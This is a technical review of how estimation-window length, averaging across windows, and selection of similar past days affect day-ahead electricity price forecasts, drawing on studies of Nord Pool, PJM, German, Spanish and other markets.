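An hourly electricity market sets 24 prices a day, so researchers can score far more forecasts than they can for quarterly GDP. They have also directly compared window lengths from two days to three years.

### How day-ahead prices form

Most of these studies forecast the day-ahead price. Producers and buyers submit offers and bids for each hour of the next day, and an auction sets each hour's price where supply meets demand. Wind and solar farms can offer power cheaply because they burn no fuel, while gas and coal plants ask for more. The price usually reflects the cost of the most expensive plant needed. In Britain, gas plants set the price in 98% of hours in 2021 but supplied just over 40% of the electricity (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026, *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*).

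The relation between demand and price changes when fuel costs rise, new wind and solar farms displace gas plants, or an old plant closes. Market rules also change. For example, Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, forecast German prices over a period that includes Austria's exit from the shared price zone at the end of September 2018.

A model's coefficients may drift even when the plants and rules stay the same, because the supply curve is steeper at high demand. Agrawal and O'Sullivan relate British prices in 2023 and 2024 to residual load, which is forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar output. Prices were negative only when residual load was below 5 gigawatts. At 30 gigawatts or more, the median price was £136.50 per megawatt-hour. A straight line fitted to a mild, windy month would therefore be too flat for a cold, still one.

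Forecasters often estimate a separate model for each hour of the day. The auctions for all 24 hours take place at once, so nobody knows the price for 9 a.m. when forecasting the price for 10 a.m. Power plants also face different constraints at night than at the peak. A 300-day window therefore gives each model 300 observations, rather than the 7,200 that a single model for all hours would have.

### Nord Pool and Italy

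*Size Matters* (Fezzi and Mosetti, 2020) is the main early study. It uses prices and demand forecasts from 2014 to 2016 for Italy and for Nord Pool, the Nordic market, which relies heavily on hydropower. Its eleven methods range from a regression with two parameters to a neural network with 64. They include a naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's price from Tuesday to Friday and last week's price on other days.

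Fezzi and Mosetti made forecasts for 2015 with rolling windows of up to 350 days and with an expanding window. The smallest model's shortest window was two days. For each model and hour, they chose the length with the lowest MAE and tested it on 2016. They used a 300-day window as the benchmark because energy researchers typically fixed the window at between six months and a year.

The table shows the 2015 results for hour 10, a peak hour, in Nord Pool. Errors are in euros per megawatt-hour.

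| What the model uses | Parameters | MAE, 300 days | Lowest MAE | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 2 | 6.03 | 3.21 | 6 days |
| Recent prices | 3 | 4.41 | 4.34 | 22 days |
| Demand and yesterday's price | 3 | 4.21 | 3.32 | 23 days |
| Demand and recent prices | 4 | 3.17 | 3.05 | 24 days |
| Recent prices, with more terms | 5 | 4.38 | 4.23 | Expanding |
| Demand, recent prices, day of the week | 7 | 3.21 | 3.10 | Expanding |
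| Demand, three past prices, yesterday's minimum, day of the week | 9 | 3.38 | 3.25 | 95 days |
| The same, with yesterday's maximum and last price and more days of the week | 14 | 2.87 | 2.79 | Expanding |
| Small neural network | 25 | 3.94 | 3.84 | 75 days |
| Larger neural network | 64 | 3.60 | 3.43 | Expanding |

With a 300-day window, half of these models did worse than the naive forecast, which had an MAE of €3.64. Choosing the best window lowered the error by 47% for the demand-only regression, by 21% for the model with demand and yesterday's price, and by less than 5% for every other model.

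These figures overstate the benefit because Fezzi and Mosetti used the same year's outcomes to pick each window from up to about 100 candidates. The 2016 results are a fairer test.

#### Results in 2016

Fezzi and Mosetti report that the chosen windows did better than the 300-day window in 39 of the 48 combinations of market and hour, but the errors they list give 36 wins, two ties and ten losses. Averaged over all hours, the MAE was about 11% lower in Nord Pool but only 1.5% lower in Italy. The improvement was significant at the 5% level in 18 cases, mostly in Nord Pool, and the 300-day window was never significantly better. By RMSE, the chosen windows had 30 wins, four ties and 14 losses.

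For this comparison, Fezzi and Mosetti used the best model for each hour, with either the chosen windows or 300 days. They state that they selected the models on 2015 data, but for the chosen windows, the listed model has the lowest 2016 error in all 48 cases. At hour 10 in Nord Pool, the listed model is the demand-only regression, with an MAE of €3.19. A forecaster relying on the 2015 results would have used the 14-parameter model with an expanding window, which had an MAE of €3.41, still 11% lower than the €3.83 from the same model with 300 days.

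Comparing windows within a single model avoids this problem. For the 14-parameter model, using 2015 data to choose the window length lowered the average MAE by about 5% in Nord Pool and 0.3% in Italy.

The window that worked best one year sometimes did not work well the next. In Nord Pool, the 14-parameter model would have done better with 300 days at hours 2, 3, 4 and 8. At hour 8, the expanding window raised its MAE by 26%, from €1.88 to €2.37. In Italy, the chosen window did worse in half the hours, though never by more than 3%. Fezzi and Mosetti suggest that choosing the length again every day might do better.

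#### Peak hours and night hours

Fezzi and Mosetti conclude that small models and short windows work best in volatile peak hours, and larger models and longer windows in quieter hours. In Nord Pool in 2016, the demand-only regression was the most accurate model from hour 8 to hour 20. For the model with demand and yesterday's price, the chosen windows were 14 to 28 days from hour 7 to hour 21, while an expanding window was best at hours 2 to 6.

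The 14-parameter model shows the opposite pattern. Its chosen window was 56 to 59 days long at hours 2 to 6 and an expanding one from hour 8 onwards. For the demand-only regression, the best length was between 5 and 11 days at every hour. How the time of day affects the best window therefore depends on the model.

### What a very short window supplies

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the best window. At hour 10, a model with five parameters did best with an expanding window, while a neural network with 25 parameters did best with a 75-day window. This counts against reading the results as evidence that small models need short windows because they can't describe a complicated market for long.

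Unlike the others, the demand-only regression also contains no past price. Suppose that two weeks ago, higher gas costs raised the price by €10 at every level of demand. In a 300-day window, only 14 days reflect the change, so the regression raises its forecast by about 50 cents. In a six-day window, every day does, so the forecast rises by the full €10.

A model can also get this information from recent prices. If its forecast includes 90% of yesterday's gap between the actual price and the price implied by demand, it is off by only about €1, even with the 300-day window. The four-parameter model in the table works similarly but uses the gaps from several past days.

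The hour 10 results support this explanation. With the window fixed at 300 days, the MAE was €6.03 for the demand-only regression and €3.17 for the four-parameter model. Adding recent prices reduced the error slightly more than shortening the window to six days, which gave an MAE of €3.21. In 2016, the average MAE over all hours in Nord Pool was €1.97 for the demand-only regression and €2.01 for the four-parameter model. The four-parameter model used windows of at least 200 days in 19 of the 24 hours.

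Persistent noise had the same effect in the simulation by Giraitis and colleagues. If a window of a few days performs best in a backtest, the forecaster should first check whether the model leaves out recent prices.

Yesterday's price alone may not be enough to show the current price level, because one day's price is noisy and Sunday's price is a poor guide to Monday's. The model with demand and yesterday's price still improved by 21% with a shorter window.

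The missing price level explains only part of the short window's advantage. At hour 19 in 2016, adding recent prices to the 300-day demand regression lowered its MAE from €8.14 to €3.71, but shortening its window to seven days lowered it to €3.07. Nord Pool prices spiked early that year, when demand was high and reservoirs were low. A short window also re-estimates the effect of demand, which may have become much stronger during those weeks.

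Under the rough rule used for the GDP models, though, estimating two coefficients on six observations adds at least a third to the MSFE. The six-day window is worthwhile only if the older data in longer windows are badly outdated. It may have done better than four or five days because any six consecutive days include at least one weekend day, so demand varies enough for the regression to estimate its effect.

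### From one month to three years

*Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) tests longer windows on six years of data from each of three markets: Nord Pool, the joint German and Austrian market, and PJM in the northeastern United States. Its models include the two regressions that Fezzi and Mosetti also used, one with nine parameters and one with 14.

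They fitted each model to raw prices and to prices transformed with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large values much as a logarithm does but also works for negative prices. The table gives the MAE of the larger regression, in dollars for PJM and euros for the other markets. The version for Germany and Austria leaves out expected demand.

| Market and data | 28 days | 56 days | 364 days | 728 days | 1,092 days |
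|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, raw | 3.42 | 2.42 | 2.19 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Nord Pool, transformed | 3.35 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| PJM, raw | 5.14 | 3.69 | 3.38 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| PJM, transformed | Infinite | 3.37 | 3.09 | 3.12 | 3.16 |
| Germany and Austria, raw | 7.59 | 5.39 | 4.77 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Germany and Austria, transformed | 7.56 | 5.13 | 4.62 | 4.65 | 4.74 |

In PJM and in Germany and Austria, the error was lowest with windows of around 350 to 450 days. In Nord Pool, a three-year window had the lowest error of the five lengths tested. Marcjasz and colleagues conclude that choosing one length in advance is risky and recommend averaging forecasts from several windows instead.

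Transforming the prices makes the choice of window length much less important. With raw PJM prices, a three-year window had a 28% higher error than a one-year window, but with transformed prices the difference was only 2%. Marcjasz and colleagues suggest that the long windows did badly in PJM because they included old price spikes from a more volatile period. The smaller difference supports this, since the transformation compresses the spikes and so reduces their influence on the estimates. If old data seems to make forecasts worse, a few extreme prices may be the reason.

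Very short windows are risky for these models. With 28 days of data, the larger regression has only two observations per parameter, and its errors were higher than the smaller model's in all three markets. With a year of data, the larger model was more accurate. The infinite error in PJM probably arose because the function that converts transformed forecasts back into dollars grows exponentially, so an extreme forecast becomes an absurd price.

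Many researchers now use a window of about one year as standard. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) uses 364 days because Marcjasz and colleagues found about one year to be the best single choice. That describes their results reasonably well for two of their markets but not for Nord Pool. Uniejewski and Ziel use 728 days for their price models, which have 20 to several hundred inputs, but do not compare other lengths.

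### Recent tests of windows under a year

*Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* (Michalakopoulos, Menos-Aikateriniadis and colleagues, 2025) tested windows of 7 to 90 days on 2023 prices in Greece, Belgium and Ireland. It recommends 45 to 60 days, particularly for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. But in the paper's tests, LightGBM had its lowest MAE with 90 days in Greece and Belgium, and with 60 days in Ireland.

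The test days also seem to differ between windows. The naive forecast repeats the latest prices and needs no estimation window, yet its MAE in Greece ranges from €21.1 to €26.7 across window lengths. With longer windows, the first months of the year can't be forecast. Dividing LightGBM's error by the naive error for the same window partly corrects for the difference in test days.

| Market | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
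|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Belgium | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ireland | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After this correction, a 45-day window is best in Greece and a 90-day window is best in Belgium. In Ireland, 60 and 90 days are about level. Windows of one or two weeks are clearly too short for this method. The study tested no window longer than 90 days, so it can't show whether a year would have been better.

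A short window can also worsen a forecast of the range of possible prices. *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (2026) uses past days to sample possible price paths for trading after the day-ahead auction. Limiting the sample to the last 28 days worsened the score for the predicted distribution in every version of the model, though it improved the MAE in some. A month of prices may be enough to estimate a typical value but contains few examples of unusual days.

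Agrawal and O'Sullivan chose their window lengths using data from before 2025, their test year. They used 364 days for a linear model and for a quantile regression forest, which bases its forecasts on past prices in similar conditions. They used 728 days for a neural network because it benefited from the larger sample.

The forest cannot forecast a price higher than any in its window. British prices exceeded £200 in only 30 hours of 2024, so a window of a month or two could easily contain no such price. With a year of data, the forest's 90% intervals contained 71% of the 2025 prices above £200. The neural network's intervals contained only 12%, even with two years of data, so a longer window alone does not make a model good at forecasting spikes.

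The number of inputs also limits how short a window can be. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested a regression with 247 inputs for each hour and left out a 273-day window because the estimates were unstable. With barely more days than inputs, many different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. The method's penalty on large coefficients did not fully solve this problem.

### Why a full year is often the minimum

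If a model has to learn how prices or demand vary with the seasons, its window should cover every season. A model fitted to three months of spring data can't separate a seasonal rise from a lasting trend.

Leaving the season out of the model does not remove the problem. Suppose the normal price level follows a smooth yearly wave, from €10 above its average in January to €10 below it in July. If the forecaster predicts the price with the average of the window, the season alone causes these errors:

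| Window | Largest error from the season |
|---|---|
| 30 days | €2.7 |
| 91 days | €7.4 |
| 182 days | €11.9 |
| 273 days | €12.3 |
| 364 days | €10.0 |

A short window follows the season with a small lag, and a full year averages it out. Windows of six to nine months do worse than either because they cover the seasons unevenly. In mid-July, for example, a nine-month window contains the whole winter but leaves out the previous late summer, so its average is too high when the price is at its lowest. The error from a 300-day window would be €11.8, which may partly explain why the demand-only regression did so badly with Fezzi and Mosetti's benchmark. They did not test a full-year rolling window, as their longest was 350 days.

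Other inputs can supply much of the seasonal information. Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that removing calendar variables from their models hardly changed the errors, while removing wind forecasts raised them by 19% to 38%. But the model still has to learn how prices respond to winter levels of demand and wind, and a window that covers only summer contains few examples of those levels.

Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities*, trained neural networks to forecast electricity demand using 2 to 15 months of data from London households, and tested them on the last quarter of 2013. With less than six months of data, the networks were less accurate than repeating the demand from a week earlier. A six-month window would have run from April to September and contained no winter. The researchers used 12 months as their standard length so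 that each model had seen every season.

This experiment changes both the amount of data and the seasons covered, so we can't tell which mattered more. When only two months of real data were available, training the networks first on artificial demand profiles that covered all seasons reduced the error by about two percentage points of average demand.

*Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) trains on 90-day blocks chosen for their similarity to the season being forecast, rather than always on the latest data. To forecast autumn 2024 and the following winter, it uses data from the winter of 2023/24. It chooses the blocks using a validation sample of other sites, but the method still needs data from a comparable season.

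A window should be at least a year long, and ideally longer, because a single year contains only one winter, which may have been unusually mild or cold. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Short-Term Distribution System Load Forecasting* (2024) reports that all its models were more accurate when trained on five years of data than on one. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) also varies the training length, from three to nine years, but it changes the length of the test period at the same time, so its results can't separate the benefit of more training data from the difficulty of forecasting further ahead.

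*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) varies how much recent history models receive as input when forecasting solar and wind power. Some of them are foundation models, pretrained on many different series. Extending the input from 6 to 24 hours lowered the solar error of one foundation model, TimesFM, from 4.28% to 3.71%. A 24-hour input covers the daily cycle of sunlight, but estimating the parameters of a model that uses it could still require a year or more of data.

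## Backtests on electricity: averaging windows and selecting similar days

In *A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows*, Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron (2018) brought window averaging to energy forecasting, after statisticians had tested it in simulations and on economic series. Averaging over windows of 28 to 728 days gave better forecasts than choosing a single "optimal" length, and averaging over a few selected windows did better still. They recommend three short windows (28, 56 and 84 days) and three long ones (714, 721 and 728 days).

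### Why two windows can beat one

Suppose each price contains unpredictable noise with a variance of 100, which no choice of window can remove. A short window gives forecasts that are right on average but noisy, with a typical random miss of €4. A long window gives steady but outdated forecasts that are always €4 too low. Each window then adds 16 to the mean squared error, on top of the 100 from noise.

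Averaging the two forecasts halves the random miss and the constant miss to €2 each. The excess error falls to 4 + 4 = 8, which lowers the MSFE from 116 to 108 and the RMSE by about 3.5%. The next table also covers a calm market, where the long window is not outdated, and a market that has changed more.

| How far the long window is off | Excess error, short window | Excess error, long window | Excess error, average of both |
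|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| €4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| €8 | 16 | 64 | 20 |

In the first and last rows, one of the single windows beats the average, but the forecaster would have to know in advance which one. Averaging loses a little accuracy when the right window is obvious, but it prevents a large loss when the forecaster would have chosen the wrong one. Choosing a window by coin toss would give twice the excess error of averaging in every row.

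Averaging helps more when forecasts from different windows have different errors. Windows of 721 and 728 days share 99% of their data, so averaging their forecasts changes almost nothing. This may be why averaging a few windows can work better than averaging all of them. Of the 673 windows between 56 and 728 days, only 57 are 112 days or shorter, so an equal average of all 673 gives these short windows less than 9% of the weight. An equal average of three short and three long windows gives the short ones half.

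### Averages compared with the best single window

Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron tested averages in the same three markets where they compared single windows. The table gives the MAE of their larger regression, in dollars for PJM and euros for the other two. The six windows are 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days. The single window is the best of five lengths from 28 to 1,092 days, picked with hindsight.

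| Market and data | Best single window | Average of all, 56–728 days | Average of six | Six, weighted by past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, raw | 1.981 | 2.083 | 2.026 | 2.006 |
| Nord Pool, transformed | 1.960 | 1.937 | 1.854 | 1.855 |
| PJM, raw | 3.383 | 3.399 | 3.435 | 3.321 |
| PJM, transformed | 3.093 | 3.042 | 2.989 | 2.980 |
| Germany and Austria, raw | 4.769 | 4.714 | 4.734 | 4.732 |
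| Germany and Austria, transformed | 4.616 | 4.587 | 4.592 | 4.591 |

With transformed prices, the average of six windows beats the best single window in all three markets, by 5% in Nord Pool, 3% in PJM and less than 1% in Germany and Austria. With raw prices, it does worse than the best single window in two of the three. These results mostly agree with Serafin and Weron (2018), who summarized the early evidence as showing that averaging usually beats even the window that looks best in hindsight.

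Giving more weight to windows that have recently produced accurate forecasts helps most with raw PJM prices, where the long windows contain old price spikes. Elsewhere it changes the MAE by 1% or less.

Averaging does not protect against a very bad forecast. The smaller regression, fitted to 28 days of transformed PJM prices, had an MAE of $68. Including that window in an average of six gave an MAE of $13.80, compared with $3.08 when the shortest window was 56 days. *Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* therefore recommends short windows of 56, 84 and 112 days instead of 28, 56 and 84. Taking the median of the six forecasts would also help, since one extreme value barely changes a median.

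### How averaging became part of the standard benchmark

Researchers who propose a new method for forecasting day-ahead prices often compare it with LEAR, the LASSO-estimated autoregressive model. LASSO regression penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, so the forecaster can start with a long list of past prices and market forecasts, and the estimation drops those that add little.

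In *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues published LEAR as open software, together with data from five markets. They re-estimate it every day on windows of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, three years and four years, and average the four forecasts. The table shows the MAE over a two-year test period.

| Market | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 years | 4 years | Average of the four |
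|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| PJM | 3.48 | 3.47 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.01 |
| Belgium | 6.92 | 6.80 | 6.59 | 6.63 | 6.14 |
| France | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 3.98 |
| Germany | 4.28 | 4.18 | 3.93 | 3.99 | 3.61 |

The average has a lower MAE than the best of its four members in every market, by 3% in PJM and 6% to 11% in the others. These differences are statistically significant. The gains in RMSE are smaller, and there is no gain in Germany, where the RMSE is 6.51 for the average and 6.50 for the four-year window.

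The gain can't come only from using more recent data, because the two short windows on their own do worse than the average. But the comparison includes no window between 12 weeks and three years. A window of about one year, the best single length for two of the three markets in the previous table, might have come closer to the average.

Lago and colleagues also averaged four neural networks, all trained on the same four-year window but with different settings. The average had an MAE 3% to 6% lower than the best single network, so averaging can help even when the models share a window. Neural networks have more to gain from this than linear regressions because their tuning involves chance. Refitting a linear regression gives a different forecast only if the window or the inputs change.

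The LEAR average came within 2% of the best single network in four markets and beat it in France. Re-estimating it took 20 to 25 seconds on a laptop, compared with two to five minutes for one network. Lago and colleagues recommend averaging only about four to ten forecasts, because a large collection is more likely to include an extreme one.

Later studies changed the set of windows. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026), which uses LEAR as a benchmark for pretrained models, replaces the two long windows with windows of two and three years because it has less data. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) averages windows of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 years. An average without a short window reacts slowly when the market changes, and the forecasts in it have more similar errors. Results reported for "the LEAR ensemble"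 in different papers therefore don't always come from the same method.

*LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) tries to avoid choosing windows by hand. It reduces the forecasts from many windows to a few common components and combines those with a LASSO regression.

### Selecting past periods with similar prices

The windows in these averages all end with the latest available day. Some researchers instead choose estimation data that resemble the day being forecast, as in the earlier example of 90-day blocks matched to the season. A cold, windless day in January may resemble days from the previous January more than the mild, stormy week just before it.

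Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022), in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, select whole periods. They treat each hour of the day as a separate series and proceed as follows:

1. Take the last 728 days and search for up to 12 change-points, which are dates when the mean or the variance of the price changed.
2. If there are none, use all 728 days.
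3. Otherwise, take the period since the latest change-point and find the range that contains the middle 95% of its prices.
4. Keep each earlier period whose median price lies within that range, and drop the others.
5. Estimate the regression on the data that remain.

For example, if prices since the latest change-point have mostly been between €20 and €55, an earlier period with a median of €38 stays in the sample, but one with a median of €70 does not. An algorithm called Narrowest-Over-Threshold finds the change-point dates by focusing on the shortest stretches of data that seem to contain a change.

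They tested the method on German prices from 2019 and 2020. In the table, "standardised" means they only subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, and "transformed" again refers to the inverse hyperbolic sine.

| Method | Prices | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 728-day window | Standardised | 8.29 |
| Average of six windows | Standardised | 8.03 |
| 728-day window | Transformed | 7.73 |
| Selected periods from 728 days | Transformed | 7.60 |
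| Average of six windows | Transformed | 7.10 |
| Average of three short windows and the selected periods | Transformed | 7.08 |

Selecting periods lowered the RMSE by 1.7%, but by only 0.2% when combined with averaging. Neither difference was statistically significant. Transforming the prices lowered the RMSE by 7%, and averaging six windows lowered it by another 8%. The search for change-points made the calculation take six times as long, though that was still only five seconds a day.

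This experiment does separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of using more recent data. Nasiadka and colleagues also ran the transformed model with each window length from 56 to 728 days on its own. The best length in hindsight, 233 days, did slightly worse than the selected periods. The average of six windows therefore had an RMSE at least 6% lower than any single window's.

The selection uses only prices, which may explain part of its modest effect. A price of €50 can result from cheap gas on a calm day or expensive gas on a windy one, and the relation between demand and price may differ between the two. Two periods can have similar prices but require different coefficients, as in the first section's example, where a coefficient changed sign without affecting the distribution of prices.

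### Selecting similar days with nearest neighbours

The Autoregressive Hybrid Nearest Neighbors (ARHNN) method selects individual days by comparing market conditions as well as prices. Nitka, Serafin and Sotiros proposed it in 2021. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) revised it and tested it on three markets.

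For Germany and Spain, their version describes each day and hour by eight numbers: the previous day's price at the same hour, its last price, its lowest and highest prices, the forecast residual load, and the prices of coal, gas and carbon allowances. It standardises these numbers to comparable scales, then calculates the Euclidean distance between each of the last 728 days and the day to be forecast.

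For example, suppose only residual load and the gas price mattered, and tomorrow's values are 1.5 and 2.0 standard deviations above average. A day last week with values of −0.5 and 2.0 is at a distance of 2.0. A day last winter with values of 1.4 and 1.2 is at a distance of about 0.8, so it counts as more similar even though it is much older.

The forecaster then estimates the usual regression on the k most similar days. A small k gives a closely matched but noisy sample, so the choice of k involves the same trade-off as the length of a window. ARHNN handles it in three steps:

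1. For each day in a validation sample of past days, forecast the price with every reasonable value of k and record the value that gave the smallest error.
2. Forecast tomorrow's price with each of the recorded values.
3. Average these forecasts.

Which value of k worked best on one past day is largely luck, but averaging over many such values reduces the effect of chance. ARHNN therefore combines selecting similar days with averaging forecasts.

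Serafin and Nitka also tested simpler versions without averaging. One always uses the 182 most similar days, and another uses the 364 most similar. A third keeps all 728 days but weights each by one over its distance, so the winter day in the example would count about two and a half times as much as the one from last week.

#### Results for 2021 to 2024

Serafin and Nitka made forecasts for Germany, Spain and New England with the same kind of regression, changing only the data and the averaging. These are the RMSEs for Germany, in euros per megawatt-hour.

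| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 728-day window | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of six windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Average of all 673 windows | 25.3 | 45.1 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| ARHNN | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| 182 most similar days | 23.4 | 43.0 | 22.9 | 34.7 |
| 364 most similar days | 26.0 | 45.2 | 24.0 | 34.9 |
| All days, weighted by similarity | 26.5 | 46.5 | 24.4 | 34.2 |

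In 2022, averaging six windows lowered the RMSE by 13% compared with the 728-day window, and ARHNN lowered it by 17%. ARHNN was the most accurate method in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year, with an RMSE about 2% to 13% below that of the six-window average. The differences were largest in New England in 2023 and 2024. In Spain in 2023, the six-window average had an RMSE 1% lower than ARHNN's.

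However, the only single window in this test was 728 days long. If the model just averaged past prices, the latest 56 days would get 8% of the weight in that window, 21% in the average of all 673 windows, and 40% in the average of six. A single window of 140 days would also give them 40%. Because the test didn't include such a window, we can't tell how much of the 13% came from averaging and how much from giving recent data more weight. The German results for 2019 and 2020 show that averaging can improve on any single window, but the market was much calmer then.

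The same problem affects the selection of similar days. Coal, gas and carbon prices move slowly compared with electricity prices, so days with similar fuel costs are often recent ones. When gas prices were far from their earlier levels, the 182 most similar days may have come mostly from the preceding year. Comparing them with the 182 most recent days would have tested whether similarity matters apart from recency.

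Selecting similar days seems to contribute more to ARHNN's accuracy than averaging does in most cases, although Serafin and Nitka conclude that averaging contributes most. In ten of the 12 combinations of market and year, using the 182 most similar days without any averaging achieves at least two thirds of ARHNN's improvement over the 728-day window. In Germany in 2022, it lowers the RMSE from 50.5 to 43.0, and averaging over different values of k lowers it only slightly further, to 41.9. Averaging matters more in Spain in 2022 and 2023.

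The simpler version also took only 1.3 seconds to produce four years of forecasts for New England, while ARHNN took almost 15 minutes. But the forecaster has to choose k, and the best value was often 100 days or fewer in volatile periods and 200 to 300 days when prices were low.

Serafin and Nitka standardised the prices but did not compress the spikes. In the German data for 2019 and 2020, the original ARHNN with standardised prices had an RMSE of 7.86, compared with 7.73 for an ordinary 728-day window with transformed prices. Choosing better data may therefore help less once a few extreme prices have less influence on the estimates.

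### Averaging compared with break detection

In the slide presentation *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market*, Zaborowski and Weron compare averaging across windows to using windows that start at an estimated break. They forecast prices in four European markets for 2023 to 2025.

Zaborowski and Weron detect breaks with an algorithm called PELT, which divides the past into segments and allows at most five breaks. It can be applied to the price, expected demand, renewable output or residual load. The break dates may differ between these series, so they also average the resulting forecasts.

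For averaging, the backtests use equal weights on various sets of windows from 28 to 728 days, and weights estimated with LASSO or elastic net. Elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squared coefficients. When two windows give almost the same forecast, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, while elastic net tends to share the weight between them.

The presentation lists the five best methods on each measure across the four markets, apparently by the geometric mean of their ranks. The two economic measures come from trading with a battery. Opportunity cost is the profit lost compared with a perfect forecast, and the Sharpe ratio is the average profit divided by its standard deviation. The number after LASSO or elastic net shows whether the method selects from every 7th or every 14th window length.

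| Rank | MAE | RMSE | Opportunity cost | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LASSO, 14 | Elastic net, 14 | Elastic net, 14 | Elastic net, 14 |
| 2 | LASSO, 7 | Break detection | Equal average, 28 to 728 days, every 7th | Equal average, 28 to 728 days, every 7th |
| 3 | Equal average, 56 and 728 days | One 728-day window | Elastic net, 7 | LASSO, 14 |
| 4 | Elastic net, 7 | LASSO, 7 | Equal average, 28 to 728 days, every 14th | Equal average, 28 to 728 days, every 14th |
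| 5 | Elastic net, 14 | LASSO, 14 | One 728-day window | Equal average, 28 to 728 days, every 28th |

A combination of windows ranks first on all four measures, while break detection makes the top five on only one. This supports Zaborowski and Weron's conclusion in favor of averaging, though less clearly for RMSE, where the simple 728-day window ranks third, just behind break detection and ahead of every equally weighted average.

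The average of two windows, 56 and 728 days, ranks third by MAE. It needs no estimated weights and only two estimations a day. The top-ranked methods learn their weights from three years of past forecasts, so they need a longer history and can lose accuracy if the best weights change.

### Averaging forecasts of the whole distribution

A trader may also need to know how uncertain a price is. *Averaging predictive distributions across calibration windows for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (Serafin, Uniejewski and Weron, 2019) extended window averaging to forecasts of the price's probability distribution.

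Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, test it for Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. They use only one year of past data at a time and compare three ways to turn a price forecast into a distribution:

- Historical simulation adds the forecast errors of the last 182 days to tomorrow's forecast, giving 182 possible outcomes.
- The quantile regression machine estimates how each percentile of the price depends on the forecast.
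- Multiple split repeatedly divides the past year at random, estimates the regression on one part and collects its errors on the other.

They score the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower, and so better, when a distribution is narrow and close to the outcome. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error.

| Market and method | CRPS, one window | CRPS, averaged windows | Change |
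|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, historical simulation | 17.80 | 16.74 | −5.9% |
| Germany, quantile regression machine | 17.22 | 16.23 | −5.7% |
| Germany, multiple split | 18.31 | 16.42 | −10.3% |
| Spain, historical simulation | 12.93 | 12.18 | −5.8% |
| Spain, quantile regression machine | 12.84 | 12.05 | −6.1% |
| Spain, multiple split | 12.71 | 12.02 | −5.4% |

Averaging helps every method in both markets, even though the shortest window has only 42 days for estimating 17 coefficients. For historical simulation and the quantile regression machine, the single window has 182 days and the averaged windows have 42, 56, 178 and 182. This comparison also lacks a short window on its own, so it does not separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of recent data.

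For multiple split, averaging also changes the amount of data. The single version estimates the coefficients on 182 days, while two of the four averaged windows have more than 300, which may partly explain the large improvement in Germany. Averaging also made the multiple-split intervals slightly too narrow. Their 95% intervals contained 94.3% of German prices and 94.2% of Spanish ones, down from 95.4% and 95.5%.

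Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2024) let the weights of the windows change over time in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*. They forecast five-minute prices in South Australia from 2018 to 2021 with quantile regression forests trained on one month, three months and one year of data. They then combine these forests with two other models using a regression that they re-estimate every day and that can use different weights for each quantile.

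The one-year forest had the best CRPS of the three, at 38.5, and the one-month forest had the worst, at 39.3, although the one-month forest was better for a while in early 2020, when the pandemic began. The combination had a CRPS of 37.0, but it also includes other types of models, so the improvement is not due to the windows alone.

### Accuracy and trading profit

A more accurate forecast should earn more money for traders who use it. Researchers often test this by simulating a battery owner who buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one.

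In Serafin and Nitka's version, the battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. The trader picks the two hours that maximize (0.9 × selling price) − (buying price / 0.9). With forecast prices of €60 for buying and €160 for selling, this is €144 − €66.70, or about €77. The trader goes ahead if the result is at least €50, the assumed cost of wear on the battery.

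ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and year, but it did not produce the highest total profit in any of them. The following totals cover all four years.

| Method | Germany, € | Spain, € | New England, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 728-day window | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |
| Average of six windows | 58,058 | 11,165 | 2,724 |
| Average of all 673 windows | 57,284 | 11,707 | 2,636 |
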